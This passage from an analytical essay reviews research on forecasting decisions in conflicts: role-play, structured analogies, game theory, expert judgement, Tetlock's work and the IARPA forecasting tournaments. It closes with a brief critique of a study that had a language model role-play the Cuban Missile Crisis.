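Some wrong forecasts are more useful than others. Green had judged usefulness himself in 2002, but this time he asked five people to rate each of the 31 options from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast, given what actually happened. One rater gave 10 to a long football strike, which was the real outcome, 8 to a medium strike, 4 to a short one and 0 to no strike. Green took the median rating of each option. Forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6 and those from game theorists 4.3, while options picked at random would have averaged 4.1.

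The raters agreed only modestly, and on three conflicts no option had a median rating of 10. One rater complained that the "compromise" option in the Nurses Dispute was "wishy-washy". The disagreement also affects the accuracy scores, because Green counted the highest-rated option as the correct one. In Personal Grievance, where two or three options partly fit, the answer counted as correct therefore depended on five people's opinions.

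In practice, someone using these methods would collect several forecasts and choose the most common one. This gave the right decision in seven of the eight conflicts for simulated interaction and in three for game theorists. Collecting more forecasts makes the answer that forecasters favour most more likely to come out on top, which helps if that answer is correct and hurts if it is wrong.

The seven successes out of eight might have been six if a couple of groups had decided differently. In six conflicts, at least 59% of the role-plays reached the real decision. The seventh success must be either Telco Takeover or Artists Protest, and in each of these only four groups got the decision right.

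Green himself listed several limits. He had no evidence of formal models, so he proposed a study that would require game theorists to supply them. His sample of eight conflicts was small, and choosing ones with readily available information might have excluded the kinds that suit game theory. Most of the option lists were written after the event, so he also called for more research on unresolved conflicts. The timing of the lists is more of a problem for the claim that simulated interaction would be right 62% of the time in a live dispute than for the comparison between methods, since everyone had the same options.

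### The structured analogies procedure

Experts asked to predict decisions in a conflict often think of a similar conflict. Green and Armstrong suspected that they tend to find a case that supports the forecast they already favour, and then stop looking. They gave the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after relying on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

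Structured analogies makes experts search more widely and takes the final forecast out of their hands. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the conflict, with advice from neutral experts or from experts with opposing biases, and lists the possible outcomes if feasible.
2. The administrator recruits people likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
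3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
4. The expert notes the similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one of the listed options.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule chosen in advance.

Green and Armstrong's rule was to take the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogy. If there was a tie, they took the outcome with the most support from that expert's analogies.

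### Testing it on experts

They recruited experts through mailing lists on conflict management, forecasting, marketing and international relations, and sent them only conflicts likely to be relevant to their field. About 1% of the people they contacted took part. The 97 forecasts made using structured analogies were 46% accurate, compared with 32% for 106 forecasts by experts using unaided judgement. Structured analogies did better on all of the eight conflicts except the Nurses Dispute. The probability of so large an advantage by chance was 0.04.

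The two groups were not formed at random. Green and Armstrong sent out equal numbers of each version in the first round, then mostly asked for structured analogies, which took more effort. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgement because the experts could not think of an analogy. These forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so the decision did not directly favour structured analogies. But it meant that the structured-analogies group included only experts who had thought of an analogy. For Telco Takeover and the Water Dispute, all the "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had tried and failed to think of one.

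A fairer comparison keeps all the experts in their original groups, which is possible for the other six conflicts. The counts in the working paper imply that experts asked for analogies, including those who had none, were right 43% of the time on these conflicts, compared with 32% for experts given no method. The group asked for analogies was therefore still more accurate overall, although it did better on only four of the six conflicts.

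Forecasts from experts with two or more analogies were 56% accurate, against 38% from those with only one. When the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy, either personally or through someone close, accuracy reached 60%. This last figure comes from only 23 forecasts across eight conflicts, so it could easily have been quite different with other experts. Still, an administrator can count an expert's analogies before knowing the outcome, so the count is a practical way to choose whose forecasts to use. People with more years of experience in conflict management were not more accurate. Compared with chance, the forecasts of people with at least five years reduced error by 21%, and those of less experienced people by 26%.

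The experts also made their own predictions after rating their analogies, and 42% of these were right. Most of the improvement over unaided judgement therefore seems to come from thinking through the analogies, with the rule adding a little more. The rule helped most in the 22 cases where experts contradicted their own evidence, where its forecasts were 45% accurate, compared with 25% for the experts' own. More elaborate rules that used all the analogies were only 39% or 40% accurate.

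Working with colleagues did not help. Experts who collaborated were right 42% of the time and those who worked alone 44%, even though the collaborators typically had more experience (14 years versus five) and spent longer on each case (45 minutes versus 30). Only 22 of the forecasts were collaborative, and Green and Armstrong did not know how the colleagues had worked together.

The 2004 working paper, which supplies the figures for individual conflicts, and the version published in 2007 have the same main results. In the 2007 version, Green and Armstrong again reported 32%, 46% and 60%, and again found no benefit from collaboration. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), had reported almost the same result, with 45% for structured analogies.

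### All the methods compared

Each cell gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement, novices | Unaided judgement, experts | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | 17 | 5 (60) | 10 (20) | 6 (17) | 27 (11) | 29 (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25 | 13 (38) | 18 (11) | 29 (17) | 57 (14) | 60 (10) |
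| Distribution Channel | 33 | 15 (68) | 38 (17) | 23 (13) | 50 (12) | 75 (12) |
| Telco Takeover | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (8) | 0 (7) | 8 (12) | 40 (10) |
| Zenith Investment | 33 | 35 (43) | 36 (14) | 22 (18) | 38 (8) | 59 (17) |
| Personal Grievance | 25 | 35 (31) | 31 (13) | 43 (7) | 36 (14) | 60 (10) |
| Water Dispute | 33 | 51 (35) | 50 (8) | 75 (8) | 92 (12) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses Dispute | 33 | 64 (45) | 73 (15) | 50 (14) | 57 (14) | 82 (22) |
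| Average, each conflict counting equally | 28 | 31 (354) | 32 (106) | 31 (101) | 46 (97) | 62 (105) |

Simulated interaction was the most accurate method on every conflict except the Water Dispute, where structured analogies was two percentage points ahead. Its 62% accuracy includes every role-play, whereas the 60% for the best-placed experts covers only a selected minority. However, a structured-analogies forecast takes one expert about half an hour. According to Green's thesis, the 105 simulated interactions used 492 participants, or nearly five per forecast.

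### Telco Takeover from start to finish

In August 2001 the American telephone company Alltel offered to buy a smaller rival, CenturyTel, for $43 a share, more than 40% above the market price. Alltel had just declined CenturyTel's offer to sell only its mobile business. CenturyTel's board rejected the bid. The company's managers and employees held 30% of the votes, and its rules did not allow the whole board to be removed at once, but outside shareholders wanted the money.

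Forecasters read about "Expander" and "Localville" and chose one of four endings. The bid could fail completely, Expander could buy only the mobile business, or the takeover could succeed either at about $43 or at a much higher price. In the end Alltel bought the mobile business, for $1.65 billion.

None of the seven game theorists or the eight experts using unaided judgement predicted the real decision, and structured analogies produced one correct forecast out of 12. In total, one of the 27 expert forecasts was correct, where random picking would have produced about seven. Students who just read the case did better, with about ten right out of 34, and four of the ten role-plays reached the real decision.

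Green and Armstrong reproduce a completed questionnaire that shows how analogies could mislead. The expert, who had more than 20 years of experience in conflict management, listed three cases known at first hand or through family. A bank takeover scored 8 for similarity, and the expert matched it to success at the offer price. A merger of government agencies scored 4 and pointed to a higher price. A merger of two facilities scored only 3, but pointed to the sale of the mobile business. The expert's own forecast and the forecast from the rule were both success at the offer price, which was wrong. In the study, experts like this one, with several analogies and direct experience of the closest, were the most reliable.

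The description may have made the correct answer look unlikely, because Expander had already refused that deal and had a policy of offering local calls wherever it sold mobile service. A reader has to imagine Expander changing its mind. In a role-play, the people representing Expander face opponents who will not sell the company but would gladly sell part of it, so the earlier offer is an obvious way to reach a deal. This could plausibly explain the better score, but six of the ten groups still reached a different outcome.

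### Later tests by other researchers

Later researchers used analogies to forecast the results of government policies and a space mission, generally with a simpler version of the method called "semi-structured analogies". Experts still recall and rate similar cases, but they then make the forecast themselves instead of having it derived from the cases by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong's own experts were right 42% of the time when they forecast this way, which suggests that the simpler version should keep much of the benefit.

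A University of Manchester thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (2011), found that structured support made forecasts of policy results more accurate than unaided judgement, and that experts did considerably better than non-experts. But the number of analogies an expert recalled did not seem to affect accuracy. This conflicts with one of Green and Armstrong's most practical findings, though the thesis dealt with a different kind of problem.

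In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts about an EU country's laptop subsidy for students and its internet-safety training for parents. The experts answered five questions, such as what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop. The average error was 95% of the true value for the 20 experts who used unaided judgement and 87% for another 20 who used semi-structured analogies, a relative reduction of 8.4%.

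All of this improvement came from one question, about how long it would take for half of the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. It took 3.5 weeks, and the unaided experts' estimates were off by an average of 7.5 weeks, compared with 5.1 weeks for the experts using analogies. On the other four questions combined, the error was 65% for unaided judgement and 72% for analogies.

A group of five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner did much better, with an error 54% lower than unaided judgement in the manuscript and 41% lower in the version that Nikolopoulos and colleagues published in 2015. The group was called an "interaction group", but nobody played a role. Because it was a single group made up entirely of people with high expertise, it is weak evidence against Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration did not help.

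The latest of these tests has similar problems. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2022), Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues gave business students a disguised account of a European space mission. The students had to choose which of five ranges contained the percentage of scientific objectives the mission achieved, so random guesses would have been right 20% of the time. Unaided judgement was right 22.6% of the time, semi-structured analogies 27.3% and interaction groups 57.1%.

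These percentages correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53, 12 out of 44 and four out of seven. Students gave the same number of correct answers with analogies as without, so the first two percentages differ only because the number of students did. The same students used the three methods in turn over about a week, so they had already considered the question twice before answering in groups. Litsiou and colleagues cite a more favourable figure from Armstrong and Green, who reported in 2018 that structured analogies had reduced error by an average of 40% in ten comparisons from only three studies.

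## What the results imply for expert forecasts of geopolitical events

People who want to know what a foreign government will do usually ask an expert. In a 2007 *Interfaces* paper on the value of expertise, Green and Armstrong compared forecasts by experts and novices who had read about the same eight conflicts and used unaided judgement. The audiences they surveyed had expected experts to be right 45% of the time and novices 30%. The experts' 106 forecasts were 32% accurate and the novices' 169 forecasts 29%, while chance would have given 28%. Experts with long experience were no more accurate than those with less, yet the experts were confident in their forecasts.

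Green and Armstrong tested whether people forecast better when they think about how often each decision occurs. They asked some novices to imagine 100 similar conflicts and say how many would end in each of the listed decisions. Others picked the most likely decision. The 89 forecasts based on frequencies were no more accurate than the 96 direct choices. This was a weak test of the value of past cases, because the novices had to imagine them. Experts using structured analogies had to name real cases, and their forecasts were more accurate.

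Green and Armstrong blamed the complexity of conflicts and the poor feedback that experts get on their predictions. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Forecasting Principles*, Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) wrote that unaided judgement is most likely to be useful for tasks such as weather forecasting, sports betting and bidding at bridge, because forecasters know them well and get good feedback.

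### Should anyone use expert judgement?

The results are evidence against relying on experts' unaided opinions to predict decisions in conflicts. Green and Armstrong concluded that nobody should use expert judgement for this purpose. Taken literally, that goes too far, because the structured analogies method also depends on experts, who supply the cases and rate them.

The near tie between experts and novices depends heavily on one conflict, Telco Takeover, where none of the eight expert forecasts was right, compared with 29% of the novices'. On the other seven conflicts, the experts averaged 37% correct and the novices 31%, counting all 354 novice forecasts. Dropping a conflict after seeing the results is no more justified here than it was when Armstrong dropped Panalba, and a six-point advantage is still small. But eight conflicts are too few to show whether experts have a modest advantage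 or none.

The disguises are a bigger problem because they were meant to stop experts from using their knowledge of particular countries and people, which is the main reason governments consult them. A specialist on the Middle East in 1975 would have known something about the rulers of Iraq and Syria, their armies and what Saudi Arabia could offer them, but none of that helps someone reading about Deltaland and Midistan. The study therefore tested whether general experience of conflicts helps people interpret a short account, and found that it helps little if at all.

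### Imagining the other side's view

Negotiators are often told to imagine themselves in the other side's position. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested whether this is enough to predict a decision without acting out the conflict. Their experts were 27 naval postgraduate students, who made 101 forecasts across nine conflicts. A group of 103 second-year organisational behaviour students made another 107 forecasts.

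According to a blog summary of the study, *Role Thinking* (2014), participants read descriptions of the conflict and of every role. They predicted which decision each party would prefer and judged how likely each party was to get its way. Novices were right 33% of the time and experts 31%, compared with 28% for chance. *Role Thinking* reports 60% accuracy for simulated interactions of the same nine conflicts, and the role-players did better on every conflict.

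The role-players had less information than the people who only thought about the roles, since each saw only their own role description. But they had opponents who could refuse an offer or make a new one. Armstrong had also found no benefit from discussing the role descriptions without acting them out.

The blog's author objected that the role thinkers worked alone, whereas groups carried out the simulated interactions, and suggested having groups do the role thinking too. That would be a fairer comparison, but group discussion alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points. In most of Armstrong's experiments, people using unaided judgement had to agree on a forecast as a group, and they averaged only 16% accuracy.

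The study tested only whether seeing the other side's point of view helps people choose the right prediction from a list. Doing so may still help someone in a negotiation avoid an insult or find an offer worth making.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He found that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields or simple extrapolation from past rates of events such as changes of leader. Many people remember the book for the claim that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024) that it did not show this.

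Tetlock's results support Green and Armstrong's view that specialists deserve less deference than they get, but they do not show that political experts forecast no better than chance. Tetlock also compared specialists with generalists who were sophisticated observers of politics, not with students, so a specialist who only matched the generalists could still have been far better than a student.

The 2024 paper also has an example of expertise helping. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as evidence, within five, ten and 25 years. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all of these forecasts.

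*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts. The score is the probability that a forecaster had rated a country that later went nuclear as riskier than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The specialists' lead was larger at 25 years than at shorter ranges.

Some of these comparisons were easy. Tetlock and colleagues point out that Pakistan was obviously a greater risk than Ireland. They also warn that the samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude and the forecasters were rushed. Still, the specialists probably could not have shown any advantage if the researchers had disguised the countries, as Green and Armstrong did.

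### The forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, most of which were settled within a year, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Another, an example from *Compromising improves forecasting*, was whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012.

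Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won the forecasting tournaments every year. The tournaments differed from Green's experiments in almost every part of their design.

| | Green's experiments | The tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which listed decision did the parties make? | Will this event happen by a given date? |
| Information | A short, usually disguised account | Anything the forecaster could find |
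| Answer | One choice | A probability |
| Revision | None | As often as the forecaster liked |
| Score | Right or wrong | Distance of the probabilities from what happened |
| Forecasters | Students and volunteers with no known record | Volunteers whose record counted |

The tournaments used the Brier score, on which lower is better. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not happen, the score is 0.98. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

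The choice of score affects who looks skilful. A forecaster might give four possible decisions in a conflict probabilities of 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%, and then see the second one happen. Green's method would count this forecast as wrong because the forecaster thought another decision was more likely. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.575, compared with 0.75 for someone who gave each option 25%. An expert could therefore be wrong in most of Green's conflicts and still have useful information about them. Green's usefulness ratings partly addressed this problem by giving credit for near misses, but a rating of a single choice cannot show that the forecaster almost chose another option.

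*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Good Judgment Project improved its forecasts. Each year, training people to consider several sets of similar past cases and avoid common errors made them 6% to 11% more accurate. People who knew more about politics or were more open to changing their minds also did better. In all four years, forecasters randomly assigned to online teams of 10 to 15 beat those working alone. Each year the project put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

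Working in teams helped forecasters in the tournament, but Green and Armstrong's experts did no better when they collaborated than when they worked alone. The tournament teams could share news and argue about it for months. Green and Armstrong's experts had all read the same short description, so a colleague had much less to add.

The project also used a computer to combine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. If the forecasters had drawn on different information, the project then moved the average further from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. It did this because people who lean the same way for different reasons have stronger evidence together than any one of them has alone.

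### Why the tournaments do not refute Green

The superforecasters showed that some people can predict world events better than others, and do so year after year. That is compatible with Green's results, because his claim was only about problems in which a few parties are already in a dispute and have to decide how to end it.

Many tournament questions had a reasonable default answer. A forecaster who knew only that presidents usually stay in office another few months and governments seldom free rebel leaders would have correctly leaned toward Kabila staying in office and Öcalan staying in prison. In a strike or a border crisis, some decision has to come soon, and past rates help less in choosing among three or four ways it could end. Mellers and colleagues make a similar point about the limits of statistical models in geopolitics. The Syrian civil war happened only once, and earlier civil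 wars are few and different from it.

Tournament forecasters can also revise their forecasts as news arrives. Someone following the Alltel bid for CenturyTel could have changed the forecast after each statement from the two boards, while a reader who saw the case once could not. A good average score over the life of a question can therefore include late forecasts that were easier than the early ones, so it does not show how accurate the same people would be when a government must choose its own move.

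Pooling the unaided forecasts in Green's hardest cases would not have corrected them. Mellers and colleagues report that more than half of the improvement from training, teams and the selection of superforecasters came from reducing noise, or random error. Random errors cancel out in an average. On Artists Protest, however, 57 of 60 novices and 18 of 20 experts were wrong, so their errors were not random.

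### Why Green does not refute the tournaments

Green's results are poor evidence that geopolitical forecasting is impossible. His forecasters could not look anything up. He had no record of who had been right before, and he did not try to select the best forecasters, as tournaments do. He also did not give them training or repeated feedback, which his own explanation of expert failure would suggest as remedies.

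Researchers could test the methods against each other directly by asking superforecasters to put probabilities on Green's disguised conflicts, or by having several groups of students role-play a live dispute while a tournament collects forecasts on it. Without such a test, the 62% for simulated interaction cannot be compared with a superforecaster's Brier score, because the two measure performance on different tasks and neither can be converted into the other.

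Forecasting tournaments and Green's studies test different tasks, which gives decision-makers a reason to use evidence from both. A tournament is better suited to estimating whether a crisis will break out by next summer. Green's evidence is more relevant to predicting how one government will answer another's ultimatum once the crisis has begun, though only one of his eight main conflicts was between states.

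### Formal models of politics

In role thinking, people work out what each party wants and then guess how those wishes will combine. A formal model replaces the guess with a calculation. Game theorists disagree about whether such models can produce forecasts at all. Green quotes Robert Wilson of Stanford, who said that game theory provides a list of things to take into account but no specific answers. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel held that the method they developed, conflict analysis, could usefully forecast any type of conflict.

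The best-known forecasting models are those of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University. Specialists on a country list everyone with influence over a decision and estimate each party's preferred outcome on a numerical scale, its influence, and how much the issue matters to it. A program then calculates who would gain by pressuring whom and who would give way, and repeats this over several rounds to reach a forecast.

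This division of labour is sensible because specialists know who matters in a government and what those people want, while the computer keeps track of the many moves and replies that Green and Armstrong thought too complicated for unaided judgement. The method also produces written estimates that others can question.

The strongest published support comes from the CIA, which used an early version of the model called Policon. Stanley Feder, who had worked with it at the agency, reported in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 1987 that Policon's forecasts and the agency's conventional analysis were each right about 90% of the time, but that Policon hit the exact outcome about twice as often. Bueno de Mesquita's supporters often repeat the 90% figure for Policon but less often add that conventional analysis matched it.

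Experts relying on their own judgement scored 32% in Green and Armstrong's study, so the CIA's questions must have been easier or its scoring more generous. The CIA's 90% figure therefore cannot be compared directly with the 31% for Green's game theorists. The figure also comes from inside an agency that used the model, and outsiders cannot check the individual forecasts. They cannot check much of Bueno de Mesquita's work for private clients either.

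Critics also ask how much the game theory contributes. Suppose a finance ministry wants an outcome of 20 on a scale of 100, a president wants 50 and an army wants 80. Multiplying each party's influence by its interest in the issue gives weights of 50, 40 and 60. The weighted average is (20 × 50 + 50 × 40 + 80 × 60) / 150 = 52, which can be calculated without a theory of bargaining. When Robert Thomson and colleagues compared models of European Union decisions in *The European Union Decides* (2006), simple compromise models like this did better than most of the elaborate ones. Much of the forecasts' accuracy may come from asking specialists the right questions.

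The approach also suits some conflicts better than others. A pay claim fits on a scale, but releasing water, bombing a dam and declaring war are harder to place on a single scale that all the parties would accept. Green's experiments don't show how well a model of this type would have done.

### Role-playing in practice

All 105 simulated interactions behind the 62% figure came from experiments by Green or by Armstrong and his colleagues. The later studies of analogies and interaction groups did not test role-playing, so they do not confirm its accuracy. Confirmation from a team that chose and described its own conflicts would be especially valuable.

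Armed forces used role-playing long before anyone measured its accuracy in this way. Armstrong recounts how senior American officers used it to examine the bombing of North Vietnam. Their games suggested that limited bombing would fail, but the government bombed anyway. People retell this story, like that of Contact Energy's trading simulations, because the role-play turned out to be right, so it doesn't show how many other games were wrong.

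A wargame also differs from simulated interaction, even when both involve people playing opposing governments. Officers may run a game to train staff or to find weaknesses in a plan, and they may run it only once. In Telco Takeover, four of the ten groups reached the real decision, so a single run would probably have given the wrong forecast. Forecasting requires running several separate groups and counting their decisions.

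Role-playing need not be expensive. Armstrong cites evidence that experts and novices produce similar results in political role-playing, which would let an intelligence agency use junior staff. Even so, he wrote in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that companies seldom use role-playing formally. He added that in four decades of forecasting research he had never seen a method that improved accuracy so much.

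For his experiments, Green could interview people who had taken part in some of the disputes and ask them to check his descriptions. An analyst writing role descriptions for a foreign cabinet during a live crisis has incomplete information, and some of it may be deliberately false. *Role Thinking* raises this problem and suggests that writing a good scenario under those conditions would be as much an art as a science. If the analyst misdescribes one government's aims, every group will start from the same mistake, and running more groups will not correct it.

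British officials have adopted a method closer to the tournaments than to role-play. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a government forecasting site where civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics make anonymous predictions about geopolitical flashpoints. They can comment on one another's reasoning and attend seminars on the questions. A site like this can run continuously and score forecasts, while a role-play has to be written afresh for each dispute. This may be one reason organisations have been slower to adopt role-play.

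Language models could make it cheaper to run many role-plays, but the one test against a real conflict is weak evidence that they can forecast. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a language model played the parties to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The researchers used its answers to build a tree of possible moves and replies, then found the path on which each side always made its best available choice. Of 60 such paths, 93% ended in de-escalation, as the crisis did, but only about half of the 60 began with the historical opening move.

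The labels were broad, since "de-escalation" covers many different settlements. More seriously, the Cuban Missile Crisis is one of the most written-about events of the twentieth century, so a language model's training data will have included its ending many times. Green and Armstrong excluded the answers of anyone who recognised a case, and under that rule none of these runs would count as a forecast.
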